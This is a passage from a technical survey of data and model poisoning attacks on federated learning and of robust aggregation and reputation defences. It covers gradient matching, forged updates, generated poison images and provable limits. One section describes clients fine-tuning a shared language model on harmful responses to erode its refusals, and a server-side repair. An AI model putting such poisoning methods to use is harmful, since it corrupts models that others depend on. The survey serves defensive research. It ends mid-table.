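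$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here ε is the maximum size of the small change, m is the number of rare inputs, and σ_min (the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals) measures how distinct the signals are. A model that is easy to fool therefore has a backdoored version with similar weights. The condition is demanding because the layer must receive at least as many numbers per example as there are examples. The theorem also doesn't show that a client could reach those weights just by training on bad data.

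### Gradient matching

Clean-label poisoning is harder, because the attacker cannot use wrong labels. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a dog. The obvious method is to add the photograph to the training data with the label "dog", but anyone who looked at the data would notice. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead alter photographs of dogs so slightly that they still look like dogs. Training on these photographs changes the model in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

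Let g_target be the gradient for the otter with the wrong label, and g_poison the sum of the gradients for the altered dogs with their correct labels. The attacker chooses the alterations, δ, to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}}(\delta) \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{poison}}(\delta) \rVert}$$

This is the same cosine distance that FLAME uses to compare clients. The attacker ignores the gradients' lengths because they change a lot during training.

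To find the alterations, the attacker takes a model already trained on clean data and starts with random changes to the dog photographs. It then adjusts the pixels in 250 small steps to reduce the distance, and after each step reduces any pixel change that is too large. The attacker also shifts, crops or flips the pictures at random before each step, because the victim's training program may do the same. It repeats the process from eight random starts and keeps the best result.

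Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step on the poisoned data also makes the model more likely to misclassify the target. The alterations are calculated for only one version of the model, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but they did in an experiment.

On CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the training images by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 made a new model misclassify the target 90% of the time. Two older methods succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same test. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time. The poisons worked less well on types of network that weren't used to make them. In one benchmark, they succeeded 45% of the time on the type used to make them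 but 8% of the time on a very different type. Making the poisons with several types of network raised the 8% to 35%.

Attempts to filter out the altered images did little better than random guessing. Adding the noise that differential privacy requires helped, but enough noise to reduce the attack's success below 15% also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 points.

All these tests used a single dataset stored in one place. In federated learning, an attacker who controls a client can mislabel the otter directly. Gradient matching makes more sense for an attacker who controls no clients and has to get pictures onto honest users' phones, for example by posting them online. Those users would then label the pictures correctly and train on them without knowing they are poisoned.

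### Two kinds of alignment

Gradient matching aligns the gradient of innocent-looking data with the direction the attacker wants to move the model, while mimicry aligns a malicious update with honest clients' updates. A poisoned dataset can therefore look innocent to a person but still produce an update that differs noticeably from those the server receives from honest clients.

Whether one attack can both look honest and steer the model depends on the angle between the attacker's direction and the honest one. Suppose honest clients send (1, 0) and the attacker wants to push the model towards (0, 1). A client that trains on equal amounts of clean and poisoned data might send (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each direction. With 80% clean data, it would send (0.8, 0.2), which has a similarity of 0.97 to the honest updates and 0.24 to the attacker's direction. This update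 closely resembles an honest one but still pushes the model slightly towards the attacker's goal in each round. If the attacker wanted to push towards (−1, 0) instead, any similarity to the honest updates would push the model away from that goal.

An attacker can poison the model while sending honest-looking updates when its goal barely conflicts with what the model learns from honest clients. A backdoor on rare inputs or an error on one photograph might qualify, but an attempt to make the model worse at everything would not. Even a single wrong answer conflicts somewhat with honest training. In Geiping and colleagues' experiment, training on clean data consistently pushed the model away from the wrong answer they wanted.

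The gradient matching objective does not reward an update for resembling those of other clients. An attacker could add a term that does, using the server's last global update to estimate the direction of honest updates, as BAPerturb does. The attacker would then have to sacrifice some progress towards its target to make its update look more honest.

### Turning a forged gradient into a dataset

In the examples so far, a client that writes its own update can do things that a data poisoner cannot. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that in some systems this advantage disappears. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client n keeps its own model, θ_n, and the server maintains a shared model, w. Training minimises

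$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert w - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how badly each client's model fits that client's data, D_n. The second sum keeps the clients' models, θ_n, close to the shared model, w, and λ controls how strongly. In each round, a client updates its own model and sends the server the gradient 2λ(w − θ_n). The server adds up these gradients and moves w a small step in the opposite direction.

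Suppose the models have one parameter, λ is 0.5, and nine honest clients have so much data that their models stay at 1. An attacker wants to bring the shared model to 0. With the shared model at 0, each honest client would send 0 − 1 = −1, for a total of −9, so the attacker can hold it there by sending +9.

The conversion into a dataset takes two steps:

1. The attacker finds a client model that would produce the forged gradient honestly. A model of −9 works, because 0 − (−9) = 9.
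2. It creates data that trains a client to have that model. If the model predicts an answer by multiplying the input by its parameter, the attacker labels an input of 1 with −9, an input of 2 with −18, and so on. With enough of these examples, the untampered program learns a model close to −9 and sends about +9 by itself.

Under the theorem's conditions, a forged gradient can bring the shared model to a chosen target if and only if poisoned datasets can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The loss must be convex, which roughly means that it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The server must use a constant step size, and the forged gradient must settle to a fixed value as training goes on. Any client with enough data consistent with some model must also end up with approximately that model, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove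 that this last condition holds for linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models.

The method was tested on MNIST with ten honest clients, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to read every zero as a one, every one as a two, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 images. Most of the effect came from choosing random images near the boundaries between classes, where each label reveals the most about the model that produced it. However, some of the images had impossible pixel values. A version with valid pixels was equally effective but needed much more data.

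The equivalence doesn't guarantee that either attack will work. When the researchers penalised the distance between models instead of its square, the forged gradients failed, because this limited the length of each client's gradient to at most λ. The same limit applies to data poisoning.

The theorem also shows that known limits on defences apply to data poisoning. If F of N clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average will be less than F / (N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest clients. With two malicious clients among ten, this limit is a quarter of the largest disagreement. The best possible guarantee therefore becomes weaker as honest clients' data becomes more varied.

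Most modern systems use deep neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Swapping two neurons leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so many different sets of parameters fit the same data equally well, and the client may not learn the set the attacker intended. The result still roughly applies when clients train only the last layer, if the attacker can create inputs that produce the required signals there. The theorem also covers only the final shared model, so data that replaces an honest-looking forged gradient might still produce suspicious updates during training.

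Farhadkhani and colleagues present their result as a reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues' doubts about forged gradients. The result shows that protecting the client's software isn't always enough, but it doesn't address the objection from Shejwalkar's group to the number of malicious clients that papers assume.

### Generated images

Plain label flipping can make a client's update stand out. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this effect in *PoiCGAN* by generating new images instead of relabelling real ones. They use a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator creates images for a requested label and a competing discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real images with that label.

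PoiCGAN trains its discriminator on mislabelled images. If the attacker wants scratches classified as stains, the discriminator learns to accept real scratches labelled as stains as genuine. The generator then learns to produce scratch-like images when given the label "stain". The attacker stops after about 200 training steps. Too little training leaves the images too unlike the source class for the attack to work, while too much makes them nearly identical to real ones, so the method becomes ordinary label flipping.

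Liu and colleagues tested the attack on pictures of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. Eight of 20 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attack's average success rate was 83.97%, which was 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points higher than those of three older attacks. The abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the improvement over those attacks. Average accuracy on the ordinary task fell by less than nine points.

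The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a defence. RLR adjusts the server's learning rate when clients' updates look abnormal.

| Defence and dataset | Label flipping | Best of the three older attacks | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, power lines | 8.7% | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| RLR, steel | 25.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Krum, textures | 15.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

These results are less conclusive than they look because each defence was tested on only one dataset. Krum's guarantee covers at most three malicious clients among the ten in a round, and the tests had about four. The power-line test was also small. Its percentages fit a class with 23 test images, which would make 56.5% only 13 images. The attack may well be harder to detect than label flipping, but these experiments don't show how it would perform with a more realistic share of malicious clients.

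### Safety attacks on language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model, which means training an existing model further on their own examples. In federated instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response. The good response to a harmful instruction, such as a request for help with a crime, is a refusal. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied clients that instead train on harmful responses to these instructions.

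The attacker can easily get such examples from public safety-research datasets that include responses labelled as unsafe, or generate them with another language model. In the experiments, the attack lowered the model's safety rate by as much as 70%. Six existing defences improved safety by at most four percentage points.

Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to similarities between honest and malicious clients' training. Honest clients mostly teach the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful questions the same way. Both kinds of training discourage refusals, so the updates look alike. The attacker therefore gets much of the benefit of mimicking honest updates without calculating what one looks like.

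The paper's own defence repairs the combined model instead of looking for malicious clients. After combining the updates, the server trains the model for a few more steps on harmful instructions paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The ordinary examples are meant to keep the model helpful. The server can take the examples from an existing dataset or have either another language model or the damaged model generate them. When a model generates them, the server adds a safety reminder to each harmful instruction to obtain a refusal.

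This repair raised safety by up to 69 percentage points, and in some cases the model became at least as safe as one trained without malicious clients. The server works only on the combined model and doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method should be compatible with secure aggregation. Ye and colleagues recommend it as the last step before release, when malicious clients have no later round in which to undo it.

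But the server can repair only behaviour that its operators think to include in its examples. Refusing harmful requests is an obvious candidate. If a malicious client had instead taught the model to give a wrong dose for one rare medicine, a few extra steps of safety training would probably leave the error in place.

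## Why similarity tests miss these attacks

A Little Is Enough gets past Krum because its updates can be closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to one another. Each client computes its gradients on small random batches of its data, and in a model with many parameters, the resulting noise alone puts honest updates far apart.

### Distances between noisy updates

Suppose every honest update is the same average plus independent noise, with a standard deviation of σ in each of the model's d parameters. The difference between two honest updates has a variance of 2σ² per parameter, so the distance between them is about

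$$\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma \approx 1.41\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

A malicious client sends the honest average shifted by 0.5σ in every parameter, as in A Little Is Enough. Its distance from an honest update is about

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}\;\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 1.12\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

Krum therefore ranks the malicious update above the honest ones. Chance is unlikely to change this because, with a million parameters, the random variations largely cancel out, and the distances between honest pairs typically vary by less than 0.1%. A threshold strict enough to reject a distance of 1.12σ√d would also reject every honest pair.

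Comparing angles helps only against some shifts, because it limits their direction more than their size. Suppose the honest average is 0.1σ in each parameter. Two honest updates then have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, because each is mostly noise. If the attacker picks the direction of the shift at random for each parameter, the malicious update has a similarity of about 0.02 to an honest one, so it again looks more typical than the honest updates do. If the shift opposes the honest average in every parameter, the similarity is about −0.10, which the server could notice.

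Added noise can also hide updates that are suspiciously close to the others, as it did for PoisonedFL's fakes. If the attacker adds independent noise of 0.87σ to each malicious update, its distance from an honest one rises to 1.41σ√d. Two malicious updates would still be only 1.22σ√d apart, which would expose them if every honest pair were 1.41σ√d apart. But real clients have different amounts of data and noise, so there is no single normal distance to compare with.

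### A small push over many rounds

If 20 of 100 clients send the shift of 0.5σ, plain averaging moves each parameter by 0.1σ. The average of 100 honest updates would vary by about the same amount (σ/√100 = 0.1σ), so a single poisoned round looks ordinary in any one parameter.

Over 100 rounds, the pushes add up to 10σ, a hundred times the push in one round. As with Statistical Mimicry, the noise grows more slowly, here only tenfold, to about 1σ. This assumes that the malicious clients push in the same direction every round, as PoisonedFL's fake clients do, and that the server never reduces its step size.

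It also assumes, unrealistically, that honest gradients don't counteract the drift. As the model moves away from its best state, honest gradients increasingly point back towards it. If honest training undoes 1% of the deviation in each round, the drift reaches about 6.3σ after 100 rounds and levels off at 10σ. If it undoes 10%, the drift levels off at 1σ, with random variation of about 0.23σ. The push therefore may not ruin the model, but it leaves an error that more training won't remove. The error is largest in parameters that the honest data barely constrains.

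### Why rules without memory fail

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a whole class of rules has this problem. The class consists of rules whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in each round. It includes every rule that looks only at the current round, such as the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the model's expected error after t rounds satisfies

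$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{h}\right)$$

Here f is the loss on honest clients' data, x_t is the model, x* is the best possible model, and δ is the share of malicious clients. The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises away from x*, and Ω means "at least some constant times". The error doesn't shrink as t grows. It is larger when the curvature is low, for the same reason that weakly constrained parameters drift furthest.

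The proof uses two situations that such a rule cannot tell apart. For example, suppose a model has one parameter x, up to 24 of its 100 clients may be malicious, and σ and h are both 1.

- In one situation, everyone is honest. In each round, every client has a 4% chance of drawing an unusual batch with a gradient of x − 5. All other batches have a gradient of x. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best model is 0.2.
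- In the other, honest clients always have a gradient of x, so the best model is 0. Each round, a few malicious clients send x − 5 instead, matching the number of unusual batches that chance would have produced.

In both situations, the server receives about 96 copies of x and four of x − 5. A rule that ignores names returns the same model in both, so the model must be wrong in at least one. There must also be enough malicious clients to match an unlucky round with many unusual batches. With these numbers, the proof covers about 148 rounds. Longer training requires more clients, but the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

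A server that kept records could tell the two situations apart. Over 100 rounds, each honest client in the first situation would send x − 5 about four times. In the second, the same 24 clients would send it about 17 times each, and the others would never send it.

This works only if malicious clients keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group of clients can be malicious in every round, the limit applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. They suggest that the server register all participants in advance. An attacker who can replace one fake identity with another would undo much of the benefit of keeping records.

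Memory can also disadvantage honest clients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), which studies clients that switch between honest and malicious behaviour, notes that a client's past misbehaviour can still affect its contributions after it becomes honest. This might happen to a phone whose owner has just removed malware.

### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues give the server memory without asking it to keep a file on each client. Each client i sends a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of its latest gradient g:

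$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t$$

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old gradients fade from the client's running average. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds. This averaging shrinks independent noise from σ to about 0.23σ but leaves a constant push of 0.5σ unchanged.

This reverses the ranking in the distance example. Two honest updates are now about 0.32σ√d apart, while the malicious update is about 0.55σ√d from an honest one. To make the malicious update closer to an honest update than two honest updates are to each other again, the attacker has to reduce its push below 0.23σ, or below 0.07σ with β = 0.99.

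Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with β and the step size tuned to the length of training, the average squared gradient falls towards zero over T rounds. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

With 100 clients, the term in brackets is 0.01 if there are no attackers and 0.21 if 20% of the clients are malicious, so training under attack needs about 21 times as many rounds to reach the same error. The attackers slow training but can no longer cause a permanent error.

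The proof works with any aggregation rule whose error shrinks in proportion to the attackers' share. Karimireddy and colleagues found that many existing rules didn't qualify, so they designed one called centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's combined update. It shortens any client's deviation from v that is longer than a limit τ, then averages:

$$A = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

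Suppose the guess is 1.0, the limit is 0.5, and five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −5. The server treats the last deviation as −0.5 instead of −6, and the result is 0.94. Sending −5,000 would give the same result. Unlike the median or Krum, the rule keeps every client's update.

They also consider the rule compatible with secure aggregation, since the server can send every client v and τ and needs only the sum of the shortened deviations. But if the clients shorten their own deviations, the system needs a way to check that malicious clients have done so.

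The guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients, and its constants are very loose. At 10%, it allows an error about 20 times as large as the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the constants. The proof shows how the error scales, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will be small in a particular system.

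Their tests are more encouraging. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 clients that had IID data. Five clients were malicious in most tests, and 11 were in the test of inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, the A Little Is Enough attack significantly reduced accuracy under every rule. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

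The experimental setup is closer to a group of hospitals than to a phone network, because every client took part in every round and sent one vector per gradient step. If the server selected a phone only once a month, that phone's running average would be based mostly on outdated versions of the model.

### Differences that never average out

Momentum reduces noise because one client's batches vary around that client's own average gradient. It does nothing about differences between clients' averages, which persist however many batches each client processes. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that these differences set a separate limit. If ζ² is the largest allowed average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, then for any algorithm there are clients for which

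$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta \zeta^2)$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared gradient at the model x the algorithm returns. It would be zero at the best model.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. In it, 100 clients fit a single parameter to their data. The best value for 90 of them is 0, and the other ten report that theirs is 1. The right answer is 0.1 if everybody is honest, but 0 if the ten are malicious and have invented their data. The server receives identical messages from the same clients in every round in both cases, so it cannot tell which case it is in. Its safest choice is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 either way.

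More generally, if a share δ of the clients lies at a distance D from the rest, ζ² is δ(1 − δ)D² and the two possible answers are δD apart, so the squared gap is ζ² times δ / (1 − δ). In the example, ζ² is 0.09 and the squared gap is 0.01. Better records or more computation cannot reduce the gap, because the server lacks the information to tell whether the ten clients are honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe a case in which the error can fall to zero despite non-IID data. If the model is large enough to fit all honest clients' data at once, every honest gradient is zero at the best model. Honest clients' gradients become more alike as training approaches that point, so attackers have less variation to hide in.

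However, their proof requires the honest clients to stay fairly similar throughout training. If 10% of clients are malicious, the typical difference between honest gradients would have to stay below about 0.41 times the length of their average, even if the constant in the aggregation rule's guarantee were as low as 1. A larger model also cannot reconcile clients who give different labels to the same input. It can learn to recognize both fours and nines, but it cannot correctly label one post for both a client who calls it abusive and a client who calls it acceptable.

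### Nearest-neighbour mixing

No rule can beat this limit in general, and many do much worse. In *Bucketing*, Karimireddy and colleagues bring these weaker rules closer to the limit by having the server sort the updates into small random groups, average each group, and apply the median or another rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest updates, but they can nearly double the attackers' share. If five of 25 clients are malicious, they may contaminate five of the 13 groups.

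Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the random groups with nearest neighbours and measured how well a rule works by a number κ. Whichever n − f clients are the honest ones, the combined update A has to satisfy

$$\lVert A - \bar\Delta \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f} \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta \rVert^2$$

where Δ̄ is the average honest update. A smaller κ is better. Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). The table gives this minimum and the guarantees they derived for three rules, leaving out constant factors, for 100 clients.

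| Rule | 5 malicious | 20 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Krum | 1.06 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Median | 1.11 | 1.78 | 9 |

With few attackers, the trimmed mean comes close to the minimum, but the guarantees for Krum and the median stay near 1 because these rules may ignore honest clients whose data is unusual.

Nearest-neighbour mixing corrects this before the server applies the rule. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including the update itself. For updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −5, with f = 1, the first four all become 1.05, and the last becomes −0.5. The median was 1.0 before mixing and is 1.05 afterwards, which equals the average of the honest updates.

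Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing reduces κ to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

If the original κ stays below a fixed number, the new κ shrinks along with the attackers' share. The remaining error then matches the limit δζ² up to a constant factor. The guarantee always holds when clients compute gradients on all their data, but only on average when they use random batches.

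Because of the factor of 8, the formula can give a κ′ lower than κ only when fewer than one client in nine is malicious. In a small group, a few malicious clients are enough to exceed that share. In the paper's MNIST tests, four or more of 17 clients were malicious, so the improvements there went beyond what the formula guarantees.

The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks when four of 17 clients were malicious and honest clients' data differed greatly. The attacks were A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, label flipping, sign flipping and copying an honest client. The geometric median is the rule RFA uses.

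| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case accuracy, but even 79.0% is 19 points below the 98.0% the model reached without an attack. The figures are also the highest accuracy at any point in training, which favours the defences. Mixing didn't help in every case. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing.

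### Honest minorities behind the threshold

A server that tightens its threshold to exclude more attackers can also exclude honest clients with unusual data. In the model with d parameters, suppose ten of the 100 clients type in Welsh, and their data shifts their average update by 0.5σ in every parameter. Each of these clients lies about 1.5σ√d from a client in the majority. A malicious client that shifts its update by 0.5σ in every parameter and adds as much noise as an honest one lies at the same distance.

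Momentum at β = 0.9 makes the honest Welsh minority stand out as much as the malicious clients. Both groups are about 0.60σ√d from the majority clients, which are about 0.32σ√d from each other. A threshold of 0.45σ√d therefore excludes both groups, and a threshold of 0.65σ√d admits both.

Several aggregation rules neglect minority data even when they use no threshold and there is no attacker. In *Bucketing*, Karimireddy and colleagues gave 20 honest clients MNIST images sorted by digit, with each digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging and centred clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The last three rules learned only the two or three most common digits. Bucketing raised the median's accuracy to 95.6%.

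This can happen even with IID data. If half of all images show one digit and a quarter show another, and each client computes its gradient on a single image, most gradients in any round come from those two digits. In *Learning from History*, the median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy in this test, which is the two digits' combined share of the data. Larger batches solve this when data is IID, but not when each client has only certain digits.

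An attacker can make a minority's position worse by copying another client. In Karimireddy and colleagues' "mimic" attack, every malicious client sends the same update as one chosen honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. No test of an update's content can exclude the copies and keep the original. With five malicious clients among 25 and non-IID data, accuracy was 92.7% under plain averaging, 91.5% under centred clipping, 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum. FoolsGold, which penalises similar clients, would probably suppress the honest client along with the copies, so an attacker could use it to remove an honest client of its choice.

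Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, show how attackers can make a rule discard half of the honest clients. The rule averages the n − f updates that agree most closely. Suppose three of nine clients are malicious (n = 9, f = 3), three honest clients send 1, and three honest clients send −1. If the malicious clients send 2, the six closest updates are the 2s and the 1s. The server discards the three honest updates at −1 and gets an average of 1.5, although the honest average is 0.

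Boudou and colleagues use this construction to show that forged updates can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned datasets can. They measure how much the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. For simple convex models, when f of the n clients are malicious and f is at least n/3, forged updates can increase this change by an amount that grows with √(f / (n − 2f)), compared with only f / (n − f) for data poisoning. A forger can watch the other clients' messages and adjust its own in response to a single altered example, whereas a data poisoner has to choose a dataset beforehand. Boudou and colleagues have no comparable proof for smaller numbers of attackers.

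Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that excluding outliers may be unethical, even if it makes the model more accurate on average. An unusual dataset may represent a minority's view on questions such as which words count as hate speech.

EnCAgg is designed to recover honest updates that clustering leaves out. Zhang and colleagues set the width of a cluster using the distance between clients known to be honest, then generate artificial gradients around its edge to connect it to honest updates outside. This kept more honest updates in their tests, but they don't prove that the artificial gradients will never connect the cluster to a malicious update just outside it.

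### Proved limits and failed tests

A server can escape the limit on memoryless rules by using momentum, provided that the malicious clients keep their identities. The limit from non-IID data applies to any algorithm that relies only on what clients send, even one that uses momentum. Both are worst-case results, meaning that some problem defeats the algorithm, though a given real dataset may not. In the mimic test, for example, centred clipping scored only about one point below plain averaging.

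Newer theory has made the worst case more precise. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed noise and client differences together. They allow honest gradients to differ by a fixed amount, ζ, plus an amount proportional to the length of the average gradient, with B as the proportion. Without momentum, the error that remains after long training is of the order

$$\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{\kappa\,\zeta^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

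Momentum removes the σ² term, but provably, nothing within this framework removes the ζ² term. Under the formula, a guarantee can also weaken quickly before attackers reach a majority. With B = 1 and a rule with the lowest possible κ, the term for client differences is about 0.5ζ² when 20 of 100 clients are malicious and about 33ζ² when 33 are.

Such results depend on what the proof assumes about the aggregation rule. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also constructs two training problems with different best models and shows that some rule meeting the formal definition of robustness gives the same result for both. This limits what the definition can guarantee, but a particular rule that meets it might still do better.

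A defence's failure in an experiment is weaker evidence, because a small change to the defence may reverse it. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, A Little Is Enough reduced a model protected by Krum to 10.2% accuracy, but adding nearest-neighbour mixing raised it to 78.3%. Success in a test is equally limited evidence. The geometric median kept 92.0% accuracy against A Little Is Enough but only 57.9% against simple sign flipping.

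Better rules can reduce the losses from noise or a poor choice of neighbours, but they cannot determine whether ten unusual clients are honest if honest and malicious clients would send the same updates. For that, the server needs evidence from outside the updates, such as its own clean data. Ruan and colleagues leave methods that use such data out of their analysis, on the grounds that servers often don't have any.

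## How reputation scores decide who counts

A server that keeps records can detect behaviour that is not visible in any single round. The simplest such record is a reputation score, a single number for each client that the server revises as the client sends more model updates.

The designer of a reputation system has to decide what evidence to gather in each round, how that evidence changes a client's score, what score a newcomer gets and how the server uses the scores. The server can use them for admission (shutting out clients below some threshold), selection (picking high scorers more often) or weighting (giving high scorers' updates more influence on the model).

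### How a score adds up weak evidence

Many systems use a moving average. If e is the evidence about client i from one round, usually a number between 0 and 1, the score r becomes

$$r_i^{t+1} = \beta\, r_i^{t} + (1-\beta)\, e_i^{t}$$

This is the same formula as momentum, applied to a verdict on the client instead of its gradient.

Suppose a filter rejects 60% of malicious updates and 20% of honest ones, so 40% of malicious updates get through in each round. The server records 1 when the filter accepts a client's update and 0 when it rejects one. With β at 0.95, honest clients' scores settle around 0.80 and malicious clients' around 0.40. Each score typically varies by less than 0.08, so the server can separate the two groups almost perfectly. With β at 0.5, the scores typically vary by 0.23 to 0.28 and the groups overlap.

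The longer memory makes scores slower to change. With β at 0.95, a score needs about 14 updates to move halfway from its starting value to its final level. If the server picks a tenth of the clients in each round, that takes about 140 rounds, which is most of the training run in many of the experiments described so far.

Averaging also can't separate attackers from honest clients when the filter treats them the same way. If an attacker's updates resemble honest ones closely enough that the filter accepts them equally often, the attacker and the honest clients all settle at a score of 0.80. If the filter rejects an honest client every time because its data is unusual, that client's score falls to 0, just as a persistent attacker's would.

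Other systems add or subtract a fixed amount after each round, or multiply the score by a fixed factor. With these rules, designers can easily penalize bad behavior faster than they reward good behavior. The starting score matters most where clients come and go, because a high one gives unknown clients influence immediately and a low one keeps honest newcomers out.

### Two early systems with opposite evidence

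In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, Xu and Lyu (2021) score each client by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the server's combined gradient. The score is a moving average with β = 0.95, and the server rescales the scores to sum to 1. With N clients, the server permanently removes any client whose score falls below 1/(3N), a third of an equal share.

The scores also determine what each client gets back, because Xu and Lyu wanted to reward contributions as well as stop attacks. A large bank, for example, may not want to train with small ones if every bank receives the same model. In Xu and Lyu's system, a client with half the highest score receives only the larger half of the changes to the model.

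In tests on MNIST, clients that sent random numbers to get the model without contributing were removed within five rounds. Clients that labelled ones as sevens were harder to identify because nine-tenths of what they taught the model was correct.

The system's most impressive result is misleading. With ten honest clients and 11 that flipped labels, the honest clients' models still classified 99.1% of ones correctly, and the attack never succeeded. But when Xu and Lyu checked the reputation scores in further tests, with five honest clients and two, five or ten attackers, almost every run ended with only attackers in the system. The honest clients had lost their reputations and been removed. They then trained alone, so the attack could no longer affect their models.

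*CONTRA*, by Awan, Luo and Li, uses nearly the opposite evidence. Like FoolsGold, it treats close agreement between clients as a sign that one attacker controls them. The server adds up each client's past updates, compares these totals using cosine similarity, and averages each client's few highest similarities with other clients. Every client starts with a reputation score of 1. In the image tests, a client lost 0.1 if its average was above a set threshold and gained 0.1 otherwise. The server then divided all the scores by the largest.

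A client whose update closely resembles everyone else's would therefore score well under Xu and Lyu's system and badly under CONTRA. Neither rule is right in general. Agreement with other clients is good evidence of honesty when most of them are honest and have similar data, but not when one attacker controls many of them.

CONTRA reduces the weight of suspicious clients in the current round, as FoolsGold does, and uses the score to decide who takes part in later ones:

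$$p_i = C + \lambda\, r_i, \qquad \lambda = C(1-C)$$

C is the share of clients that the server picks per round. With C at 0.1, a fully trusted client gets a value of 0.19 and one with a score of 0 gets 0.10. Awan and colleagues call this value a probability, which would let the least trusted client take part about half as often as the most trusted. But their algorithm ranks the clients by this value and picks the top tenth, so a tiny difference in score can keep a client out.

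In label-flipping tests, CONTRA averaged 80.8% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for FoolsGold, and cut the attack's average success rate from 3.2% to 0.9%. Most tests used 100 clients, of whom 5% to 50% were malicious. FoolsGold had already stopped most of the attack, so there was little room to lower the success rate further.

Like FoolsGold, CONTRA is weaker against a single attacker than against a group, because a single attacker has no accomplice to resemble. When Awan and colleagues replaced 20 attackers with one, the attack's success rate rose from 1.9% to 8.43%. Adding Multi-Krum reduced it to 2.7%.

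### FLARE: three kinds of evidence

Younesi and colleagues published a defence called FLARE alongside their Statistical Mimicry attack. FLARE gives each client three evidence scores, on the idea that a system using several kinds of evidence might avoid depending on one assumption about attackers.

| Evidence score | What the server compares | Formula, with the settings used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
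| Consistency | The client's update with the average of its own past updates | 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × cosine similarity |
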